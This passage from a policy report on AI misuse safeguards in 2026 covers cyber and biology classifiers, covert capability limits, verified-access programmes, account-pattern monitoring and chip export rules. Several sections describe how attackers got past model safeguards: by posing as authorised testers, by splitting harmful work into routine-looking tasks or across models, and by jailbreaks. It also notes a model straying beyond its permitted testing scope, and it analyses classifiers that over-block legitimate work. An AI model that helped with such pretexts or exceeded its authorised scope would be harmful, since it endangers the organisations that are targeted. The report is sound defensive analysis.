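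At that rate, a million harmless conversations would produce about 10,000 wrong flags. Reviewers use these flags to decide where to look, but that many errors would be intolerable if every flag blocked someone. The figures come from comparing one automated system with another, so they leave out any harmful conversations that both missed. Even so, Zhang and colleagues report that the method has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified.

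### Four categories of cyber request

Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four categories. A conversation in any category can be assessed after the reply, so there is no separate category for watched requests.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, removal of stolen data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block for the general public |
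| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, repairing known flaws, studying logs after an attack | Allow |

The prohibited category contains work that Anthropic thinks would help attackers far more than defenders, although defenders regularly do some of it too. Security professionals do high-risk work every day. Anthropic acknowledges that only context separates the legitimate cases from the harmful ones, and it blocks both until it has better ways to give access only to people it knows to be honest.

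The student, the hospital and the intelligence service all ask for any flaw that an attacker could exploit. Fable 5's category for this request depends on whether other widely available models could find the flaw. Anthropic reasons that if they could, letting defenders find and repair it is beneficial, whereas a flaw that only Fable 5 can find would give an attacker something new. This is a sensible use of marginal risk, but nobody knows how hard a flaw is to find until someone has looked for it. A classifier that checks the model's answer has more information, though it would still have to guess whether a rival model could have produced the same answer.

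Fable 5.1 has a simpler rule that lets everyone look for flaws in source code, the text that programmers write, but not in compiled binaries, the versions that computers run. Anthropic chose this rule because defenders usually have the source code, while attackers often do not. The student and the hospital's team both submitted source code, so they would get help. The hospital's team would not get help testing a commercial product whose supplier kept the source code secret, but the intelligence service would get help with any free software whose source code is public. The rule is easier to apply than the old one, but because it relies on the form of the code to infer the user's role, it blocks some defenders and helps some attackers.

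Anthropic also deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this extra zone the safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model so that it could release the model's other abilities to the public.

### How much traffic the safeguards affect

Anthropic's figures are easy to confuse because each covers something different.

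| Date in 2026 | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| June | Fewer than 5% of sessions | Fallbacks on Fable 5, on average |
| June | About 0.03% of traffic | Limits on AI-development requests only (an estimate) |
| August | About 85% fewer fallbacks | Biology on Fable 5, after an update |
| September | About 60% fewer interruptions per session | Cybersecurity in Claude Code, Fable 5.1 against Fable 5 |
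| November | About 55% fewer blocks | Fable 5.2 against Fable 5.1 |

The 5% figure comes from Anthropic's launch announcement, and Kelly quotes the company's September figure. The November figure comes from early testing across three Anthropic products. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) breaks it down into about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks. If those were the only two kinds of block, cybersecurity would have made up about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks. Fable 5.2 still sends blocked cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, but it sends blocked biology requests to the newer Opus 5.

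Only the first two figures are shares of traffic. The other three are reductions in blocks, which can happen because the classifier gets better at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones or because the company decides to allow more. Both happened with Fable 5.1, whose safeguards allowed searches for flaws in source code and triggered less often on purely defensive work. Anthropic considers Fable 5.2's safeguards as robust as those of Fable 5.1. To check this, an outsider would need both the number of blocks and the share of dangerous requests that each version catches on the same test.

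An average can also hide how unevenly fallbacks affect users. Suppose that 3% of users work in security or biology and that all their sessions fall back, along with 1% of everyone else's. If everyone has the same number of sessions, the average is about 4%. The company could truthfully report that fewer than 5% of sessions fall back, even though those specialists lose their chosen model in every session.

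### OpenAI's routing

OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a similar method, adopted earlier in 2026 for GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. Automated monitors looked for suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which was less capable in this field. OpenAI expected this to affect "a very small portion of traffic" but gave no number, so the share can't be compared with Anthropic's 5%. It warned that the monitors might also reroute legitimate work, and gave users a way to report mistakes.

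OpenAI's early checks applied to accounts. Users who lost access to the stronger model could regain it by joining the company's trusted access programme. OpenAI recognised that the programme would not suit everyone, so it planned to check individual requests instead in most cases. An account-level check is harder on honest users, since one misread request can affect their later, unrelated work, but it is also harder to evade, because rewording the request does not restore access.

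GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, combines the two. The standard version refuses advanced security tasks such as writing proof-of-concept exploits, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company also trained the model to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk, so two people can send Astra the same request and get different answers. The overview gives no share of traffic either. Before the release, OpenAI also described monitoring that can stop potentially unauthorised activity, so a task that passes the first check may still not finish.

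### Security researchers and programmers blocked by mistake

Complaints about Fable 5 began within days of its release. *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité* reports that simple tasks such as analysing code set off its filters, which frustrated security researchers. Some blamed keyword matching. Anthropic's description of the probe suggests a more sophisticated method, but researchers whose code reviews set off the filters cannot tell which method flagged them.

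The strangest case involved Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* reports that almost every session on his account switched to Opus 4.8 at the first message, including one where he had typed only "hello". He said the model had read no files and used no tools, so neither can explain the block. He also said the switch happened without notice, although Anthropic had promised to inform users. Whatever the cause, his rate was far above the 5% average.

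Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which led the US government to restrict the model for part of June. In July Anthropic introduced a new, stricter cybersecurity classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that Anthropic admitted the new classifier would also flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

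Anthropic described these extra errors as a consequence of blocking the technique, but its own evidence suggests that blocking it was not worth the errors. In its tests, Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws as Fable 5 had, and that every model tested could reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. If those results are right, the new classifier withheld help that attackers could easily get elsewhere and interrupted honest programmers more often. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but it named the models it compared, which makes the claim easier for others to check.

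Fable 5.1 reduced these errors in September, though it still blocked more defensive work than the less capable Opus 5 did. Anthropic's published rules are also not entirely consistent. Its description of Fable 5 classed taking malware apart to see how it works as benign, but an October help page warned that its classifiers might interrupt malware analysis by anyone outside its verification programme. A defender who relied on the description could easily have their work interrupted.

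### The biology classifier

Fable 5's biology safeguards were much broader than its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology requests blocked, knowing that most of the people affected would be harmless. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but only 55.56% when the testers counted refusals as failures. The safeguards must therefore have stopped it from answering more than a third of the questions.

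Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defends this choice. Helpful and harmful biology can look almost identical. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. Anthropic believed that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and that failing to catch a harmful request could be catastrophic. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months, including for people with no interest in biology.

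The company then narrowed the classifier in steps. It rewrote the rules for which content to block, describing harmless uses in much more detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It produced new training examples from those rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that the new version still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. In August, Anthropic reported that biology fallbacks had dropped by about 85% in testing. People could now ask Fable 5 to interpret their lab results or explain their symptoms, and doctors could get more help with clinical work.

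Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back to Opus 5, so professional biologists could not use Fable 5 for much of their research. The 85% reduction is good evidence that the first version blocked many requests that Anthropic never considered dangerous. It doesn't show that the remaining blocks are correct, because in dual-use research the same request can come from a vaccine laboratory or a weapons programme.

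A broad block at launch is reasonable when missing a dangerous request could be catastrophic and the company can correct the classifier quickly. The weakness is that the company decides how long the temporary rule lasts, and in this case the main correction took about two months. A regulator could let a developer launch with a broad classifier on condition that it publishes the error rate and a review date.

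### The hidden limits on AI development

Fable 5 also had safeguards against helping other companies build frontier AI, including by designing AI chips or building the systems that train large models. Anthropic said it did not want to speed up other developers whose models might pose similar risks to its own but lack similar safeguards, although it was uncertain how severe these risks were. Its terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but it expected the worst offenders to ignore them.

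*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that users received no notice of these limits at launch. The model still answered such requests, but Anthropic had made its help less effective. Anthropic estimated that this would affect roughly 0.03% of traffic, or about 300 requests per million.

The small share did not prevent a backlash. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, said it was appalling that a company would secretly reduce his access to cutting-edge models. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that developers exaggerate safety concerns to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic let itself use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging anyone else who tried. Anthropic apologised within about a day of the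 release, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff", and made the limits visible. By 11 June its documentation described an ordinary fallback to an Opus model.

Secret limits are harder to evade than visible ones, but they also mislead honest researchers and undermine independent testing. Someone trying to evade a visible block learns within seconds that a particular wording has failed and can try another. If the model secretly gives worse advice instead, the same person may spend days on experiments before suspecting anything. An honest researcher would lose those days too, and would not know there was anything to appeal. Testers could calculate both of Fable 5's science scores only because they could see which questions it had declined. With hidden limits, they could not have distinguished a weak model from a strong one whose answers were being limited.

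For cybersecurity, Anthropic had already chosen to make its blocks visible and watch for people who kept trying to get around them. It aimed to make bypasses slow and expensive enough that it could detect them before they were widely used. Users can see that a request was blocked, but not whether reviewers have noticed them. This is a better compromise than secretly degrading answers, because hidden monitoring does not mislead honest users about the quality of the work.

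Making the limits visible answered Lambert's complaint but not Howard's, because Anthropic kept the restriction on other developers and could still use the unrestricted model itself. If a lead in AI research can shift power between companies or states, a developer that decides who may use its model for such research also decides who gets some of that power.

### Rating a failure by what it adds

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. Some jailbreaks only reach requests in the safety margin, while a universal one would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour. After the June dispute, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating their severity in cybersecurity, which it had been discussing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the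 one below. The level depends on four scores:

| Score | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Adds nothing to existing tools | Greatly speeds up even experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | Works on a single flaw | Works on many kinds of attack |
| Ease of use in an attack | Needs skilled prompting and many tries | Works almost at once |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work to find, or remains secret | Is already public |

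Capability gain, measured against what other tools can already do, matters most. If it is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0, however easy or well known it is. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw then, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious. If a model found it today, the score would be zero, because every scanner detects it.

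This is the right question to ask about a single failure. Asking it would have helped in June, when people could agree on what Fable 5 had done and still disagree about how much it mattered. By Anthropic's account, weaker models could do the same things, so the capability gain would have been at or near zero. But Anthropic wrote the scale after using this argument to defend itself, so there is good reason for someone else to do the scoring.

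As in reviews of new models, a moving baseline can hide a cumulative increase in risk. If four companies released equally dangerous models within a month and all four had jailbreaks, each company could point to the other three and score its own failure as adding no risk. A regulator would therefore also need to score each failure against a baseline from a fixed date.

Adding the scores together is another weakness. A powerful jailbreak that only one trusted researcher knows about could get the same total as a mild one that anyone can look up, even though the first would be far worse if it leaked. Anthropic partly allows for this by letting reviewers raise the level set by the total, but not lower it. They may raise it, for example, when a jailbreak has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software or when no quick repair is possible.

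### What one request cannot show

Even a classifier that interpreted every request correctly could not determine why the user sent it. Anthropic's biology team expects sophisticated attackers to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. Anthropic's testing of Fable 5.1 showed a similar limit in cybersecurity. The safeguards blocked requests that stated a harmful goal, but a request that is acceptable by itself can serve a goal the user never mentions. Anthropic's usage policy also allows for the opposite error, blocking a harmless request, by stating that a block does not by itself mean the user has broken the rules.

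Users also can't prove in a request that they have permission. The hospital's team and the intelligence service can both say they are authorised to test the hospital's network. According to the system card for Fable 5.1, its underlying model accepted claims of authorisation that it could not verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. Training a model to be more sceptical would stop some liars, but it would also turn away honest testers, who have no better evidence to offer in a chat, so the proof has to come from outside the conversation.

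The company also cannot see what the user will do with the answer, because the classifier makes its decision before the user acts. Suppose that Fable 5.1 finds a flaw in a free program and suggests a repair, which its rules allow. The hospital's team might install the repair the same afternoon, while the intelligence service might study it to work out how to attack everyone who has not yet installed it.

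## Judging patterns across accounts, over time and by verified identity

The company cannot see what a user does with an answer, but it can usually see what the same user asks for next. Suppose the intelligence service asks about a second free program the following morning, then a third, and then asks for a tool that finds all three on other people's networks. A classifier that judged each request separately might allow every one, but someone who read the week's requests together would have a good idea of what the user was building.

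### How ordinary requests add up

Sometimes the danger comes from repetition, as when the intelligence service checks thousands of systems the way the hospital's team checks one. In other cases, separate requests contribute to one product. A programmer might ask in one conversation how to record a screen, in another how to make a program start with the computer, and in a third how to send files to a remote server. Remote technical support software and spyware both need all three features.

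A company that looks at whole accounts, or at several accounts together, can notice patterns that don't appear in any single request. Each pattern can also have an innocent explanation.

| Signal | What reviewers might see | Who else looks like this |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Thousands of requests an hour | A firm that leaves AI agents running overnight |
| Persistence | The same goal pursued for weeks, despite refusals | A researcher stuck on a difficult bug |
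| Range of targets | Systems that belong to dozens of unrelated organisations | A security firm with many clients |
| Linked accounts | Several accounts with the same payment details or the same unfinished code | Colleagues in one office |
| Mismatch with stated purpose | A "student" working on a power station's control software | A student on a work placement |

Several weak signals can add up to strong evidence, because each multiplies the odds of danger just as a classifier's flag does. If $L_i$ is the factor for signal $i$, and the signals are independent among both dangerous and harmless accounts, then

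$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times L_1 \times L_2 \times L_3$$

If an account has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being dangerous and then shows three signals, each ten times as common among dangerous accounts as among other accounts, the signals together multiply the odds by 1,000. This raises the chance that the account is dangerous to about 1 in 11.

However, real signals are rarely independent. A large security firm makes many requests, examines many organisations' systems and has many linked accounts, all because it is large. Multiplying the three factors would count the firm's size three times. A mismatch with the stated purpose is probably the most useful signal because it depends least on size, but the company can check for one only if the user has stated a purpose.

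### Two campaigns from 2025

Anthropic's November 2025 report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, is the closest public account of an actor like the intelligence service in the example. Anthropic had noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and traced it to a group that it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. The operators told Claude that they worked for a cybersecurity firm and were carrying out defensive tests. They split the work into technical tasks that each looked routine, and relied mostly on standard tools that honest testers also use. Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six decisions per campaign. The group targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them.

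The operators exposed themselves by keeping the activity going for so long. At the peak of the activity, Claude was making thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic then took ten days to work out the extent of the operation, banning accounts as it found them. By that time the group had already broken into some of its targets. This kind of monitoring tends to detect misuse late because a pattern has to form first.

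Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces that others could use to check its account. The case is still good evidence that a state will use a commercial model in this way, but outsiders have to trust Anthropic on the details. Sustained activity has since become a weaker signal, because many ordinary customers now leave teams of agents running for days.

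OpenAI described a much less conspicuous case in its June 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*. A Russian-speaking developer was writing Windows malware and hiding it in a fake copy of a tool for video gamers. The developer used each account for one conversation about one small improvement, then abandoned it. Each conversation alone would have looked like a programmer fixing code. The malware became apparent only when OpenAI compared the accounts, which it banned before finding any sign that the program had spread widely. A limit on requests per account might have caught the Chinese group but not this developer.

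Threat reports show only the cases that a company detected. By October 2025 OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks in a little under two years, but readers can't tell from the reports whether the total number of networks was closer to 50 or 4,000. A rise in reported cases may reflect more misuse or better detection.

Biologists who count fish in a lake have a method that could help. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. If one detection method finds $n_1$ dangerous accounts, another finds $n_2$, and $m$ accounts appear in both lists, the estimated total is

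$$N \approx \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}$$

With 60 accounts on one list, 50 on the other and 30 on both, the estimated total is 100, which means the two methods have found 80 and missed 20. If a company published the two list sizes and their overlap, a regulator would learn more than from a dozen case studies. The estimate would probably be too low, though, because an attacker careful enough to avoid one method is likely to avoid the other as well.

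### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

A user's stated purpose is more credible when someone has verified the user's identity. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (5 February 2026) starts with the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come before a repair or an attack. OpenAI had made honest security work harder by treating both cases alike, and it proposed giving verified defenders more freedom.

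The programme grew quickly. In April OpenAI said it would admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. Anthropic was then giving Claude Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations. By June OpenAI's programme had three levels of access. On 10 August OpenAI announced two new tiers under the name Daybreak, in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026).

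Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* lists the work each tier allows. In November OpenAI added GPT-6 Cyber, which requires an additional approval according to TrustList's software directory entry *GPT-6-Cyber* (2026).

| Access | Main models | Intended work |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | General models with standard safeguards | Reviewing code, repairing flaws, planning for likely threats |
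| Daybreak Blue | GPT-5.6 Sol with adjusted safeguards | Finding flaws, analysing malware, responding to attacks, checking repairs |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.5-Cyber and GPT-5.6-Cyber | Advanced research on flaws, confirming that they are exploitable, security testing |
| Red with further approval | GPT-6 Cyber | Finding and confirming exploitable flaws, and developing repairs |

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes Blue as GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber guardrails. But OpenAI's *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026) describes the safeguards as "tailored to authorized defensive security work", so approval evidently does not turn them all off.

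Red tier accounts can get far more help with advanced cybersecurity work than ordinary accounts. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cybersecurity Programme, Launches More Permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber Model* reports that in an internal test OpenAI described, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of advanced cybersecurity requests, while the standard version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%. Whether a user can get this help therefore depends almost entirely on whether OpenAI approves their application.

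According to OpenAI's help page from June, the company may ask applicants about their organisation, their security skills, the work they want to do and the workspace they will use. It then decides based on their identity, the risk, the intended use, and how far they could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Paying does not guarantee admission to the most specialised models. According to TrustList, the Red tier also requires organisations to use single sign-on and a second proof of identity at login. These requirements should make stolen passwords less useful.

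Approved users still may not steal data, create or deploy malware, or run destructive tests. They may work only on systems they own, operate, or have explicit permission to test. They may not resell their access or build it into a product for their own customers, because OpenAI would then be serving people it had never checked. Some safeguards can still interrupt approved users, and OpenAI asks them to tell it when it blocks a harmless request.

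### What a verified identity proves

An identity check can establish who someone is and where they work, but not what they intend. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that two American cybersecurity professionals had pleaded guilty to extorting companies with ransomware. One had managed responses to attacks for a security firm, and the other had negotiated with ransomware gangs on behalf of victims. Both would have looked like ideal applicants for verified access. An intelligence service can look even more legitimate by setting up a real security company with real clients and using it as cover for other work.

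Identity checks also give users more to lose and make it harder for them to open a new account after a ban. The malware developer in OpenAI's report depended on being able to open new accounts. The checks give the company a stated purpose to compare with the user's behaviour. If the hospital has registered its workspace for testing its own network, a question about a foreign power company stands out, while the same question from an anonymous account would be hard to pick out from thousands of others.

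Honest professionals can also cause alarm. In Yu and colleagues' trial, most of the testers who had a model strayed onto machines they had no permission to test. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says the company trained that model to stay within the scope researchers set. If the training works, it should prevent many accidents and make the remaining violations more informative, since fewer will be mistakes. But it won't stop a user who lies about the scope and lists a victim's network as his own.

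### Small and foreign defenders

Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told reporters in April that no one should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, but a company that approves some applicants and refuses others can hardly avoid doing so. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 organisations that had signed up. All 17 are American companies, and eight are banks or investment firms, among them JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs. They have important systems to protect, but they already have large security teams.

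The criteria favour applicants like these. A well-known bank is easy to verify and its repairs protect millions of customers, while a hospital with one overworked technician would struggle to describe its cybersecurity capabilities on a form. OpenAI also committed $10 million in credits to smaller teams, but it was looking for teams with a proven record of finding and repairing flaws, which new teams don't have.

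The freelance researcher who finds flaws in free software can apply because OpenAI accepts individuals, which makes the scheme more open than one that vets only organisations. The researcher could examine a copy of the program on a personal computer. Testing any of the hundred thousand other machines that run it would break the rules, since nobody has given permission, and that restriction seems right.

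Defenders abroad face a further obstacle, because OpenAI may not know how to check a Kenyan water company's documents, and may not want to help a water company in a country that the United States regards as hostile. An American company that decides which foreign ministries count as defenders is making foreign policy on a small scale. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announced $1 billion in September for subsidised access, training and support, in the United States and elsewhere. This could remove much of the cost problem, but it won't help anyone OpenAI can't or won't verify.

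Wrongly refusing small defenders is a serious error, because criminals who try thousands of targets get into the badly protected ones. To judge whether this happens often under Trusted Access, a regulator would need the numbers of applicants, refusals and delays, broken down by country and size of organisation.

### The American rule on rented chips

A government that cannot check what customers use computing power for can instead ask who they are and how much they use. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did this in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. American law already restricted exports of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in other countries and use them over the internet. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the restrictions by renting chips abroad.

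According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule covers any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, a group that includes China. It therefore covers a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, wherever the subsidiary's staff work. Purpose has almost no bearing on who is covered, so the rule applies to a Shanghai firm that analyses medical scans but not to a criminal gang in a country outside the group.

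The limit on computing power is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or TPP. One chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

$$989 \times 16 = 15{,}824 \qquad\qquad \frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}824} \approx 758$$

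A data centre can therefore provide these customers with about 758 such chips before it passes the limit. Running at 40% of their peak speed, the chips would need a little over a year to perform $10^{25}$ operations, the European threshold for a model with systemic risk. The limit is low enough to obstruct training a frontier model, but 758 chips could still run a great many copies of a model someone else trained.

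An exporter needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows at the time of the transaction that the chips will go to a data centre that exceeds the limit for these customers. The rule also covers later transfers, including a change of use after the original export. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they don't, they may face restrictions on future exports.

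Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, notes an exemption for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. This exemption depends on what a chip is used for, which is hard to check because the same chip can choose videos in the afternoon and train a language model at night. The rule also requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the US if the monthly reports are filed.

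The rule requires data centres that serve companies in the listed countries to identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). In January, BIS had similarly required exporters who wanted to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China to describe the buyer's customer checks and list certain remote users, as ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* explains.

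Some data centres have begun to drop risky tenants. ChinaTechNews' *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* (2026) reports that DayOne is ending its contracts with a Malaysian unit of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company under investigation over the possible diversion of Nvidia chips to China. The unit had rented 18 megawatts, enough to power almost 13,000 H100 chips at roughly 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling and other equipment. That is about 17 times the limit. But the US had also put the unit on a trade blacklist, so the new rule may not have been the main reason DayOne ended the contracts.

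The limit applies to one data centre or to a group of linked ones that share work as a single system. A customer might therefore rent less than the limit from each of several unconnected operators. The separate clusters would be much less useful for training one large model, which needs its chips to exchange data constantly, but they would be adequate for running thousands of separate agents. The rule is therefore probably better at restricting who can build a powerful model than who can use one on a large scale.

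### What fixed limits did to bank reporting

Banks have worked with rules of this kind for half a century. In the early 1970s, American regulators required banks to report any customer who deposited or withdrew more than $10,000 in cash in one day. The government then kept that threshold for more than fifty years. Because of inflation, $10,000 then would be more than $75,000 now, so the rule gradually came to cover far more ordinary transactions. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects the reports, received about 20.8 million of them in the 2023 fiscal year. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that investigators had looked up only about one in twenty of the cash reports from the previous decade.

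Criminals responded to the limit by splitting their cash into smaller deposits. Congress made this a crime in 1986, even when the money was legal. Investigators could then look for people who repeatedly deposited $9,500, but shopkeepers whose takings happened to be about that much looked the same. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax matters examined a sample of cases in which the IRS had seized money on suspicion of splitting, and found that about nine in ten involved money from legal sources. Congress restricted such seizures in 2019.

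Banks must also judge which activity is suspicious and report it, whatever the form of payment. FinCEN received 4.6 million of these reports in 2023. In 2017, 19 banks surveyed by the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, reviewed about 16 million alerts from their monitoring systems and filed about 640,000 reports. Among the banks that kept track, a median of 4% of reports led to any follow-up from law enforcement. If that share held for all 19 banks, about one alert in 600 led to a follow-up.

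The trade group had an interest in making the rules look wasteful, and an old report can become useful when a new investigation begins. But banks still have an incentive to file too many reports, because the extra filings take only some staff time, while filing too few can lead to very large penalties. In 2024 TD Bank agreed to pay about $3 billion over failures that included leaving most of its transactions unmonitored. AI companies would also report too much under a law that punished them only for missing a dangerous account. A regulator could reduce the excess by publishing how many reports proved useful, and by letting companies send brief counts for weak signals and full reports only for strong ones.

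A fixed limit on tokens or spending would have the same weakness as the cash limit. It would also flag more harmless users and fewer dangerous ones every year, even if nobody tried to evade it. Suppose a company reviewed every account that spent more than $500 in a day. Each year, more ordinary customers would pass $500 as they gave more work to agents, while attackers would need to spend less. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against AISI's hardest simulated network cost $168, so an attacker could make two such runs a day without triggering a review.

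Splitting activity across accounts is also easier than splitting cash deposits, since accounts cost little to open and don't require a visit to a branch. A limit should therefore apply to the total across linked accounts, both per day and per month. Exceeding it should lead to something mild, such as a short review. Banks do not normally freeze a customer's money because of one cash report, and the tax authority's seizures show what can happen when officials treat an attempt to stay below a limit as proof of guilt. The company might do better still to count the distinct outside systems involved. A homework program involves none, and the hospital can state in advance how many its network includes.

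### The privacy cost

A company has to keep months of records to notice a pattern over that time. Many business customers ask AI providers for zero data retention, which means the provider does not store their requests and answers. According to OpenAI's help page, Trusted Access does not include zero data retention by default. The hospital could therefore be leaving a list of its own unrepaired flaws on another company's computers. A thief who stole the records of a few hundred trusted customers would have a guide to breaking into all of them.

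Linking accounts intrudes further on privacy, because the company has to compare the payment details, devices and writing habits of mostly innocent people. Users may also have told a chatbot about their health, marriage or politics, which a bank statement reveals only indirectly. A journalist investigating spyware, or a dissident trying to learn how a government could trace a phone, will produce some of the same signals as an attacker. American banks are not allowed to tell customers that they have filed a suspicious-activity report about them. If AI companies adopted the same secrecy, users they had wrongly flagged would have no chance to explain.

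A company could avoid some of this surveillance by keeping running totals for a year, such as the number of outside systems an account has touched, and deleting the text after a month unless a total looked strange. It would lose some evidence, particularly about slow projects whose parts look harmless until the last one is added. That loss is acceptable for most users. Keeping records longer is easier to justify for accounts with access to the most capable cyber models, because there are few of these accounts and their users have agreed to be checked.

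### Work split between providers

Each provider sees only its own customers. If five companies each let an unverified user scan 100 outside systems a day, one person with an account at each could scan 500 while looking like an ordinary user to every company. Someone could also divide a project among providers. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt showed in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) that a person could give the difficult but harmless parts of a task to a strong, well-guarded model and the openly harmful parts to a weak one. Together, the models could do what neither would do alone. Because the strong model never produced anything harmful, its provider could keep perfect records and still not detect the misuse.

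Banks have the same problem, and the law gives them two partial remedies. Every bank sends its reports to FinCEN, which can piece together one person's payments across several banks. Banks may also share information directly when they suspect money laundering or terrorism, with legal protection if they follow the rules. AI companies have started on the second remedy. In 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses. They could also exchange scrambled versions of the payment details behind banned accounts, which would let each company look for matches without handing over its customer list.

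A central office that received usage records from every provider would see far more, but it would also hold the largest collection of private conversations ever assembled, and it would be run by a government or by someone a government could compel to hand it over. A narrower office could receive only confirmed cases of serious misuse and warn the other providers. That would have helped against the malware developer if he had moved to a rival's model after OpenAI banned his accounts. It would not help against anyone who finished the work on a downloaded model, because providers have no record of that.

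## How governments drew the line in 2026

In June 2026, ten days after President Trump signed an order disclaiming any intention to license new models, the US government ordered a provider to withhold a model from everyone in a certain group. Over the next few weeks the government sorted models, then users, then organisations, without publishing a test for any of them.

### A threshold set by a classified test

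Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), signed on 2 June, created the category of "covered frontier model". It gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities and to decide what result would put a model in the category. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting other officials.

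The order therefore classifies models by what they can do. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen would not qualify unless it was also good at hacking. The order does not define cyber capabilities, so it's unclear whether they include code-breaking. That question became urgent later that year because of the two companies' discoveries.

A participating developer can ask the government whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government helps choose these partners. The order doesn't limit how long they can have the model before its public release.

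An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), but Trump rejected it out of concern for innovation. The difference is considerable because, at METR's current doubling time, the longest time horizon grows by about a fifth in 30 days and by more than three-quarters in 90. A developer can keep working on its next model during a review, but customers are left using an older one.

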